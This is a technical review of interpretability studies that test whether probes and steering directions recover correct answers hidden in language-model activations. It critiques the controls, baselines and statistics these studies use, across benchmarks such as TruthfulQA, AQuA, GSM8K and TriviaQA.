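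The TruthfulQA prompts label their options 1 to 4 and the BBQ-Age prompts A to C, so KAPPA cannot have worked there by raising the logit of one particular symbol. Park and colleagues also measured the angle between the prediction subspace and the rows of the unembedding matrix for the option symbols. At the layers where KAPPA acts, it was about 65 to 70 degrees, clearly below the 88.7 degrees of random subspaces. Some overlap therefore exists, and a large $\alpha$ enlarges the part of the push that lies within it. They conclude that KAPPA works mainly through more abstract features, which later layers turn into a symbol. Even if they are right, this explains only how the probe's answer reaches the output. An instruction to choose the third option can take this intermediate form, and the probe can supply it whether or not the model had settled on that option.

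Park and colleagues also tested free-form answers. They gave Qwen only the question, without options, and applied KAPPA at one layer for every generated token, using the probes from the multiple-choice prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7 to 89.9% on BBQ-Age, but fell from 91.6 to 90.7% on GSM8k. The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence in the paper that the intervention affects more than the choice among listed options, since without options there are no paraphrases to eliminate. The effect is small, though. If the test used each of the 276 questions once, the percentages correspond to 115 and 122 correct answers. A general push towards denial could also produce some of the seven additional correct answers, because a denial is often true on questions about misconceptions.

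## Whether the probe reads the answer or works it out

A classifier trained on a model's activations can be more accurate than the model for two reasons. The activations may contain the answer, which the classifier only has to read. Or they may contain the information needed to work it out, such as the numbers in a sum, and the classifier may have learned from its training labels how to combine them. The second explanation becomes more plausible as the classifier is made more flexible and is trained on more labelled questions.

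### A neural network in place of the output layer

Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025), in *InnerThoughts*, replaced the output layer of Llama 3 70B with a small neural network and trained it on between 12,567 and 127,975 questions per benchmark. The language model's own weights stayed fixed. The network takes the hidden states at the answer position from all 80 layers, each a vector of 8,192 numbers, and shrinks them in three steps:

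$$\mathbb{R}^{80 \times 8192} \;\to\; \mathbb{R}^{80 \times 32} \;\to\; \mathbb{R}^{8 \times 32} \;\to\; \mathbb{R}^{C}$$

The first step reduces each layer's vector to 32 numbers, the second reduces the 80 layers to eight, and the third turns the remaining 256 numbers into a probability for each of the $C$ options. Every step normalises its input and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. The first two steps then set negative values to zero, which makes the network nonlinear. With four options, the network has about 264,000 weights, not counting biases and normalisation parameters.

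The benchmarks test algebra (AQuA, with five options), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), exam knowledge (MMLU and MedMCQA), logic (LogiQA) and the choice of a plausible continuation for a passage (HellaSwag). For comparison, Chételat and colleagues trained one logistic regression on the model's option logits and another on its last hidden state. They also fine-tuned the model itself with QLoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. Accuracies are in percent:

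| Benchmark | Training questions | Model | Regression on logits | Regression on last state | InnerThoughts | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 68,226 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| CosmosQA | 20,209 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| MMLU | 99,842 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| MedMCQA | 127,975 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| LogiQA | 12,567 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
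| HellaSwag | 31,924 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 95.5 |

A regression on the logits can correct a model's bias toward certain option letters, but it uses only information already in the model's output. On CosmosQA it gains 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 for InnerThoughts, so most of InnerThoughts' gain there requires no hidden knowledge. On AQuA the regression gains only 0.4 points, compared with 10.8 for InnerThoughts. The hidden states on AQuA therefore contain useful information that the option logits lack, and earlier layers add to it. A neural network gained 7.0 points from the last layer alone, 9.1 from the last ten and 10.8 from all 80.

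The information in the activations need not be the answer itself. The network's gain on AQuA is close to the 12.0 points from fine-tuning, which can teach the model to solve such problems better. Chételat and colleagues suggest that their network may help by learning skills the model lacks, such as algebra. Their data split is also a concern. They made the AQuA and MedMCQA test sets by splitting the training questions at random, so reworded versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets.

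A small case shows how a nonlinear reader can produce an answer that the model never formed. Suppose a planet question has two options, A and C. One direction in the activations records whether the question asks for the shortest year ($q = +1$) or the longest ($q = -1$). Another records whether planet C is nearer to the Sun than planet A ($o = +1$) or farther away ($o = -1$). Nearer planets have shorter years, so C is correct exactly when $q \cdot o = +1$. A linear probe with the score $w_1 q + w_2 o + b$ cannot apply this rule. Its scores for the two cases in which C is correct add up to $2b$, and so do its scores for the two cases in which A is correct, so it cannot make the first pair positive and the second negative. A network with two hidden units can, because

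$$q \cdot o = |q + o| - 1, \qquad |x| = \max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$$

The network would answer every such question correctly even if no layer of the model had combined the two facts. So the AQuA result shows that Llama's activations, together with 68,226 labelled problems, are enough to answer more questions correctly than Llama does, but it cannot show how much of the computation Llama had done.

### Probes for sums that the model gets wrong

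The two explanations are easier to separate in arithmetic, because we know which numbers the answer is worked out from. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000. The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and in all but one of these the hundreds digit was wrong. They therefore trained probes to predict the hundreds digit from the residual stream at the equals sign. They used 800 sums, balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, with 560 for training and 240 for testing.

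Several kinds of probe recovered the correct digit from the last layers more than 90% of the time, about as often as similar probes recovered the digit the model would output. Since the model gets about half of the test sums wrong, a probe with 90% accuracy overall must be right on at least 80% of those sums, even if it is always right on the rest. This is much stronger evidence than overall accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

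Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by looking at layer 5, where the operands are already available. Probes with one hidden layer decoded the digits of the first number with 95, 88 and 95% accuracy and those of the second with 98, more than 99 and 100%. If the decoding errors are independent, the probes decode all six digits correctly for about 78% of sums. A probe that could add would then predict the result nearly as accurately at layer 5 as in late layers. But the probes predicted the result with high accuracy only in much deeper layers, which suggests that the model had done most of the addition by then.

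The control has a gap. It shows that a probe trained on 560 sums cannot add operands in the form they have at layer 5, while later layers may hold them in a form that is easier to add. Even a linear classifier can add if the form is right. Suppose that two directions in the stream give the values of the operands $a$ and $b$. Their sum $s = a + b$ is then a linear function of the stream too, and a probe can assign each digit $i$ the score

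$$z_i = i\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 50\,i(i+1), \qquad z_i - z_{i-1} = s + \tfrac{1}{2} - 100\,i$$

Digit $i$ scores higher than digit $i-1$ exactly when $s$ is at least $100i$, so the hundreds digit of the sum always scores highest. For 652 + 185 = 837, digit 8 scores 3,100, ahead of 7 with 3,062.5 and 9 with 3,037.5. The probe has carried the one without any hidden layer. A linear probe can therefore work out an answer rather than only read it from the activations.

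Two other results from the same experiments make this route unlikely here. Sun and colleagues also tried a linear probe that outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest digit. If the stream held the operands as above, this probe would succeed as well, because rounding $s/100 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives nearly the same digit. It had low accuracy at every layer. A circular probe, by contrast, did about as well as a network with 512 hidden units. It projects the activation $x$ onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

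$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x)$$

If the stream held each operand as an angle of this kind, adding the angles would require multiplying their sines and cosines, which two linear projections cannot do. The circular probe's success therefore suggests that the late layers already represent the result.

Sun and colleagues think the stream more plausibly contains partial, noisy information about the result than a clean representation of the correct answer. They suggest that the probes learn to refine this information, while the model's output layer may fail to decode it fully. The difference matters for individual errors. If the stream supports 7 and 8 almost equally, the model may output 7 while a probe trained on many labelled errors predicts 8. Many errors may also be off by exactly one hundred, like the paper's example of 2,745 for 2,645. A probe that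 detected the error and had learned whether such errors are usually too high or too low could then work out the right digit from the model's wrong one.

Probes for the correct digit transferred to new material less well than probes for the digit the model output. When Sun and colleagues trained both kinds on plain sums and applied them to word problems that the model solved in free text, the best probe for the correct digit reached 69% and the best for the output digit 87%. In a test with more rigidly formatted solutions, the researchers flagged 178 wrong steps and prompted the model to redo them, but it corrected at most 21.

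### One direction for correct answers

With fewer labels and a simpler reader, a probe has less room to learn a task. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, use 50 labelled questions and no fitted classifier at all. They combine a question with one candidate answer at a time, without showing the other options, and take the hidden state at the last token, scaled to length one. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be this state for the correct answer and $m_i$ the mean of the states for the wrong answers. The direction is the average difference between the two over the 50 questions, again scaled to length one:

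$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} (c_i - m_i), \qquad \hat{\delta} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\lVert \bar{d} \rVert}$$

For a new question, the method picks the candidate whose scaled state has the highest dot product with $\hat{\delta}$. Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer using separate validation questions, and it was 56 to 70% of the way through each of their five models. Subtracting the wrong answers was essential because a direction from the question alone to the question with its correct answer mainly reflects the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. On the three smallest models, that direction did worse than the baseline.

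That baseline is log-probability scoring: the model computes how probable each candidate's words are after the question, divides the logarithm by the length, and the highest value wins. The table compares the two methods on ARC-Challenge, in percent, and adds the gain on TruthfulQA, where the 50 questions came from TruthfulQA itself:

| Model | ARC, log-probability | ARC, direction | Gain on TruthfulQA |
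|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0 | 44.7 | +43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 61.1 | +41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4 | 66.5 | +38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.0 | 80.0 | +41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 59.0 | +51.7 |

The gains on ARC-Challenge do not establish Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the model contains information about correctness that does not reach its output. Their baseline does not let the model compare the options, and it penalises correct answers that are worded unusually. When Park and colleagues put the options in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 90.9% and 85.0% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Their version had three options instead of the four that Armstrong and colleagues used, but this can hardly explain Llama's 26-point lead. Both models therefore give more correct answers in their ordinary output than the direction finds.

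On TruthfulQA, the direction scores 81.2% for Qwen 7B and 80.4% for Llama 8B. Park and colleagues measured 58.8% and 56.7% for the same models with the options in the prompt. The direction's scores are close to the 79.6% that TurnTrout calculated for a decision tree that doesn't see the question. The direction scores each answer separately, so it can't detect when several are paraphrases, as the tree can. But it can use an answer's style. Namjoo and colleagues found that true answers open with a negation 19 percentage points more often than false ones. If such a negation shifts the hidden state by a vector $u$, the average difference $\bar{d}$ contains $0.19\,u$, which raises the score of every later answer that opens with "No".

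Paraphrases among the wrong answers also make it easier for the direction to rank the correct answer first. According to Evans and colleagues, each question in this version has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Suppose the correct answer outscores any given wrong one 80% of the time. If there are four wrong answers and the outcomes are independent, it comes first in only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of cases. If the four are close paraphrases with nearly the same score, it comes first about 80% of the time.

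A mean can include spurious features because it captures every average difference between right and wrong answers. Armstrong and colleagues argue that only a trained probe has this problem. In their comparison, a logistic regression trained on the same hidden states scored within 2.1 points of the mean-based direction for every model on both benchmarks.

Armstrong and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative. The direction from ARC-Challenge, applied to MMLU questions on world history, beat log-probability scoring by 13.5 points for Qwen 1.5B, 22.4 for Gemma and 6.8 for Llama 1B. A clue found only in science questions could not produce these gains, but both benchmarks consist of exam questions and may share habits of phrasing. On physics, the direction gained 5.3 points for Qwen and lost 4 to 5 for the other two models. On HellaSwag it lost 11 to 27 points for all three. On TruthfulQA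 it gained 5 to 13 points, a fraction of the gain from TruthfulQA's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different notions of correctness in separate subspaces, but different wording clues in each benchmark would produce the same pattern.

In the test closest to practical use, Armstrong and colleagues had the model generate five answers to each question from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, then used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the longer, looser format of generated answers.

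Two of the paper's results cannot be right as reported. The paper reports that the correct answer outscored all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, but that share is by definition the accuracy, which was 61.1% for this model. The 69.3% is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, possibly from another question. The paper also reports that, for one layer of Llama 1B, the correct answer scored highest on 53.2% of questions and lowest on 54.0%, which adds up to more than 100%.

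### Controls for a claim of recovery

The possible objections to these experiments differ, and so do the controls that answer them:

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label control task | The probe memorises labels for inputs that recur in the test | The probe works out the answer by a general rule |
| Text-only classifier trained on the same labels | Wording clues within the classifier's reach account for the gain | Subtler clues, or facts from which the probe computes the answer |
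| Splits by question | The probe remembers which text is correct | Clues that many questions share |
| Shuffled option order | Letter or position frequencies in the answer key account for the gain | Clues in the content; correction of the model's own letter prior |
| Transfer to another dataset | The probe relies on peculiarities of one dataset | Clues that both datasets share |
| Scoring on error trials alone | The probe earns its score by repeating the model's correct answers | Elimination, or the model's visible second choice |
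| No correctness labels | The probe learned the task from the answer key | The method found a feature other than correctness |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second memorised far more of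 the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

If each multiple-choice question gets a random "correct" option and no question appears in both training and test data, every probe scores about 25% on this control, however much it can memorise. The random labels therefore have to depend on something that appears in both sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a recent example, with probes that distinguish between hidden states that recover and those that fail. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe can still learn each position's success rate from the shuffled labels, but nothing more. The real probes beat this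 control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For BBQ, where "undetermined" is correct about half the time, the equivalent control would keep that share but shuffle which questions have that answer.

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random task for being unlike language, because the best solution to the task is pure memorisation, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that one can't tell whether the probe used spurious features, which is a weaker claim than saying that it did. *Information-Theoretic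 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels with the help of the representation, so a probe that has to memorise scores worse.

None of these measures would detect a probe that follows a rule such as "prefer denials", because the rule also works on new questions. A text-only classifier can detect such a probe if it has the same labels and the same split. For *Correctness Is a Direction*, one could compute the same average difference from the vectors of a small text encoder given only the answers, without the questions. For the sums, one could train a classifier on the digits of the operands with the same 560 examples. If this classifier failed to learn addition, it would be harder to argue that the probes in late layers succeed by doing the addition themselves.

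Scoring on error trials alone removes the credit for repeating the model's correct answers, but it also changes the chance level. Selecting these trials uses the answer key, which has already ruled out the option the model chose. Let $\rho$ be the share of error trials on which the probe repeats the model's choice. All of these are wrong. If the probe otherwise guesses evenly among the remaining options of a question with $k$ options, its expected accuracy is

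$$\frac{1 - \rho}{k - 1}$$

With four options, this gives 25% for a blind guesser, which has $\rho = 1/4$, and 33% for a probe that must choose among the options the model did not pick, which has $\rho = 0$. A probe trained only on error trials can learn this restriction without the experimenter imposing it, because the model's choice is never the correct label on those trials. Learning it requires information about which option the model will choose, but none about the question.

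Even one in three is too low a baseline if the remaining options are not equally plausible. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.45, C 0.35, and B and D 0.10 each, and that these probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that options with a probability of 0.35 are correct 35% of the time. Once the answer key has ruled out A, the probability of C rises to

$$\frac{0.35}{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.64$$

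A probe that always named the model's second choice would therefore be right on 64% of such errors and wrong on every question that the model had answered correctly. To count as evidence of an answer that the output doesn't reveal, a probe has to be right on more than 64% of the errors, and its score on the remaining questions has to be reported with that result.

The last control in the table removes the answer key from the search. Armstrong and colleagues cite a method by Burns and others that looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive logically consistent values, without being told which is true. The logit lens and some rankings of attention heads don't need an answer key either. Because these methods aren't given the answers, they can't learn algebra from 68,000 solved problems. They can still find the wrong feature, since the presence of the word "not" also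 separates a statement from its negation. Researchers therefore still need labelled questions to check what a method has found, but they can reserve the labels for that test.

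## Errors in which the correct answer was never formed

The controls in the previous section guard against crediting a model with an answer that the probe computed. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the model never formed the answer. If the model never formed it, no method can read it from the activations, but probes also fail for other reasons.

### Signs that the answer is missing

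When the model never retrieved or computed the correct answer, probes and lenses should identify it no more often than chance, at any position or layer. Park and colleagues found a near-zero gap on MMLU STEM, which fits this pattern.

Changing the letters or the order of the options should not help either, although reordering can make some answers correct by coincidence. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that always answers A is right in six of them, or 25%, without any information about planets. A model that wrongly associates Jupiter with the shortest year picks Jupiter in all 24 and is never right. A model that had identified Mercury as the answer would be right in more than 25% of the orders, unless its preference for A were strong enough to determine its answer in every order. In that case, subtracting a constant from A's logit would recover the correct answer.

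A null result is also informative only if the probe was tested on enough errors. Suppose the activations contain the correct answer in one error out of ten, and the probe finds it there and otherwise picks at random among the three options the model did not choose. The probe then scores $0.1 + 0.9/3$, or 40%, compared with 33% from random picking alone. With 100 errors, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference reaches two standard errors at about 200 errors.

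A linear probe can miss an answer that the model encodes nonlinearly. A probe with hidden units might find it, but such a probe can also work out an answer from facts that the model never combined, as the earlier example with two planets showed, so its success would not establish that the model formed the answer. Researchers can also miss an answer by probing too early a layer. The arithmetic probes of Sun and colleagues predicted sums well only in much deeper layers than those in which they predicted the operands well. Because a failed probe does not establish that an answer is absent, the most useful cases are those in which researchers have independent grounds for thinking that it is.

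### Facts inside and outside the training data

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, obtained such cases from OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. They had another language model write four-option questions about passages from the corpus, and compared entities that appear often in the corpus with entities that appear exactly once. For facts the models could not have seen, they took questions about events after 25 March 2025 from Wikipedia articles and from RealTime QA, a collection of current-news questions. They discarded any of these recent-event questions that the 7B, 13B or 32B model answered correctly at least once in eleven attempts when not shown the options.

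The models still chose the correct option on 33 to 44% of the remaining questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Seeing the options can evidently lead a model to a plausible answer that it never produces without them, so accuracy somewhat above chance doesn't prove that the model retrieved a fact.

The paper's main result is that models encode rare facts with 84% separability but express them only 54% of the time. Both figures are for entities that occur once, but they measure different things. The 54% is the 7B model's accuracy on questions with four options. The 84% is the average probability that a linear probe assigns to the correct answer when it reads that answer alone. A probe that assigned 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same score but could not tell which option is correct. The score also does not follow the model's accuracy. For the 32B model, it rises from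 72% on frequent entities to 84% on those that occur once, while accuracy falls from 92% to 68%.

A fairer comparison uses SAPLMA, a classifier that Ye and colleagues apply to the hidden state after the question and one option. It scores each option in turn, and its answer is the one with the highest score. Accuracies are in percent:

| Subject of the questions | 7B model | 7B classifier | 32B model | 32B classifier |
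|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Entities that occur once | 53.6 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| Later events, Wikipedia | 32.9 | 52.9 | 43.8 | 59.5 |
| Later events, RealTime QA | 33.9 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 40.6 |

For entities that occur once, the classifier beats the 7B model by 22 points and the 32B model by 11. Ye and colleagues conclude that models fail to express rare facts they have encoded and that this failure shrinks with scale. But the classifier also beats the same two models by 20 and 16 points on questions about later events from Wikipedia, whose answers the models cannot have stored. That gain must come from something else, such as clues in the wording of the options or background knowledge that makes one option more plausible. The same could explain much of the gain on rare facts. However, the classifier has no such advantage on RealTime QA, so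 the effect depends on the questions.

Part of the gain on rare facts also comes from how Ye and colleagues measure accuracy. They average the model's accuracy over eleven outputs per question, ten of them sampled from its probabilities, whereas the classifier answers once. On entities that occur once, the 7B model's most frequent choice made up 74% of its outputs on average. If this share were the same for every question, that choice would be correct on 58 to 72% of questions, and the classifier's lead would shrink from 22 points to between 3 and 18. By the same calculation, the classifier would still lead on the Wikipedia events, by at least 7 points over the 7B model and at least 4 over the 32B model.

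Ye and colleagues propose that when a model gets a fact from its training data wrong, high internal scores mean the fact is still encoded and low scores mean it is gone from the weights. They average these scores over all questions, including those the models answered correctly, so the scores don't show how many errors are of each kind.

### Answers the model ranks first but never generates

Another way to look for missing facts is to let the model answer freely many times. If the correct answer never appears, one might conclude that the model does not have it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show that this can be wrong. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. The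 degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Random scores give a $K$ of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. External scoring methods use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method has a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a large enough margin to rule out chance.

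Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 open-ended questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state after a question and an answer. They compared it with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

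The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores in each of the twelve combinations of model and question type. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of "True", and it accounts for Llama's small gap. A model's output can therefore identify some correct answers that the model is unlikely to generate, if the prompt supplies them for checking. Multiple-choice prompts also supply the answers, so a gap measured on open-ended questions probably overstates how much multiple-choice output would miss.

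In one of their examples, the question is who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. For Gemma, the probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. It would have rejected both correct answers if it had judged each one on its own, so the only evidence is its ranking of the answers.

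On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. On some of these, 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The share was 7.2% if the model also had to assign the reference answer a probability below 1%. These results are hard to attribute to a probe that learned the task from its labels, because a band's record label can't be worked out from its name the way a sum can from its operands, and Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training questions. The correct training examples were also the model's own first choices, while the wrong ones came from further sampling, so a probe that had only learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked the reference answer low. The probe could still favour answers that sound right, such as a spouse's name from the same country.

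On the remaining 47% of all questions, the model never generated a correct answer and the probe didn't rank the reference answer first. Many of these facts may be missing from the models, but the test is too strict to show that. If the correct answer outscores any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it beats 50 wrong candidates in only 0.5% of cases but beats the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question in 73%. The same activations could therefore fail this test and still support a correct choice among four options.

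### Predicting failure from the question alone

Some signs of a retrieval failure are present before the model begins to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the residual stream at the last token of a question and compared questions that the model went on to answer correctly with those it got wrong. With $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ for the average states in the two groups and $\mu$ for the midpoint between them, the score of a new state $h$ is

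$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They found the direction $w$ on trivia questions for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on vectors from a separate text encoder, which contain information about the question but none about the model's internal state. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a question the model answers correctly scores higher than one it gets wrong, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the six models:

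| Test questions | Direction in the model | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

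On trivia, the text classifier did better for five of the six models, so much of the signal there comes from the question itself, because some topics are harder. The internal direction transferred better to other facts, which suggests that it also reflects what the particular model has stored. Some models replied "I don't know" without being prompted to, and the questions they answered this way had the lowest scores.

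The trivia direction transferred poorly to mathematical word problems, though it worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". It probably did poorly on word problems because success there depends on steps the model has yet to carry out when the question ends. The model's state at that point still contains some information about whether it will fail, since directions trained on each dataset separately, including GSM8K, did reasonably well on that dataset. Most of these directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the trivia direction was the wrong one for word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also caution that nonlinear classifiers may predict success better than their linear method.

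The score can't recover an answer because it is one number for the whole question. In the planet question, a low score would mean that the model is likely to fail, but the score would be the same for Mercury and Jupiter. It is computed from the model's state before any answer appears, so it would not change if the researcher listed four different planets below the question. The score can help sort errors, though. All the questions in this study were open-ended, so none of the failures came from option letters or their order, and a low score on a factual question mostly indicates missing knowledge. A wrong multiple-choice answer to a high-scoring question is a better candidate for a case where the model found the correct answer and then lost it, but models also make confident mistakes. Mistral 7B gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of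 its highest scores.

### Answers that depend on written steps

An answer can also be missing because the model had no opportunity to compute it. Models solve many more math problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, than when they answer at once. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching to study what the hidden states of these steps contribute. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 GSM8K problems, telling them once to reason step by step and once to give only the answer. They stored the residual stream at every token of the written reasoning. In the direct-answer run, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the stored state of one reasoning token, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

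Without a patch, the direct run solved 8.7% of problems for Llama and 19.8% for Qwen, compared with 84.6% and 89.2% with written reasoning. For more than 99% of problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, even where the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one. However, each problem allowed thousands of attempts, one per combination of token and layer. With 2,750 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would produce at least one success on 99.6% of problems. The actual rate was much higher, between 20% and 31% for Llama depending on depth. Some of these successes did not require the content of the stored state, since 20.7% of successful patches still worked after Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the state with a random vector of the same length.

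After a patch, Llama was right in 62.5% of cases when it wrote out a full solution, but in only 10.8% when it gave just a final answer, hardly more than without a patch. States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than states from the last quarter, where the text often already contains the result. A successful patch probably works, in most cases, by making the model start calculating, and the answer forms in the text that follows. If patches mainly transferred finished answers, one would expect the later states to work better.

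*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the experiment to 25 tasks, 16 of them multiple-choice, and patches three late layers. At the layer used for the main results, an average of 17% of the states recovered the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Both shares are well below the accuracy of the direct run without any patch, as the last row shows (in percent):

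| Task | Answer | Llama, direct | Llama, recovering states | Qwen, direct | Qwen, recovering states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 9 | 26 | 20 | 30 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Number | 0 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Boolean expressions | True or false | 58 | 47 | 72 | 56 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | Letter | 51 | 17 | 76 | 29 |
| Temporal sequences | Letter | 78 | 16 | 73 | 23 |
| Mean of all 25 tasks | | 46 | 17 | 52 | 28 |

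On average, patching in a randomly chosen state from the reasoning therefore succeeds less often than the direct run. One reason may be that a patched run counts as a failure if it gives no readable answer. Guessing also contributes to the successes. On Qwen's six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of states recovered the correct one, compared with 22% on the other tasks. On the two arithmetic tasks in the table, however, patches succeed more often than the direct run, which almost always fails there. Guessing rarely gives the right number on these tasks.

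The same study then built a direction for each question from the average $c^+$ of its recovering states and the average $c^-$ of its failed ones:

$$d \propto c^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^-$$

Turning the last state of the direct prompt to point along $d$ raised mean accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Where both the direct answer and the written reasoning had been wrong, it produced the correct answer on 64% of questions for Llama and 70% for Qwen. But the answer key determined which states counted as recovering. If the correct option is C, the recovering states are by definition those that make the model output C, so their average may point towards that letter without containing any reason to choose it. One way to test this would be to build a direction in the same way for a randomly chosen wrong option and see whether it steers the model to that option just as reliably.

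This objection does not apply to a direction averaged over all the questions of a task, since one vector cannot contain hundreds of different answers. The averaged direction did not improve mean accuracy over the 25 tasks, but it raised Llama's accuracy from 9 to 32% on GSM8K and from 0 to 48% on multistep arithmetic, and Qwen's from 20 to 44% and from 2 to 44%. The most plausible explanation is that it makes the models carry out a calculation that they skip when told to answer directly. On these problems, the correct answer was probably absent from the direct run rather than hidden in it. Trying to predict each question's own direction from the direct prompt alone did not improve accuracy over the direct run, as one would expect if the written steps had supplied information that the direct run never computed.

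## How models choose an option first and its letter afterwards

A model that has chosen the right planet still has to output the letter next to it. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this ability multiple-choice symbol binding. They measured it by consistency, giving a model the same question with its options in every order and recording how often it chose its most frequent answer. On the planet question, a model that always chose Jupiter and output its letter would score 100%, even though every answer was wrong. A model that always output A would choose every planet equally often and score 25%.

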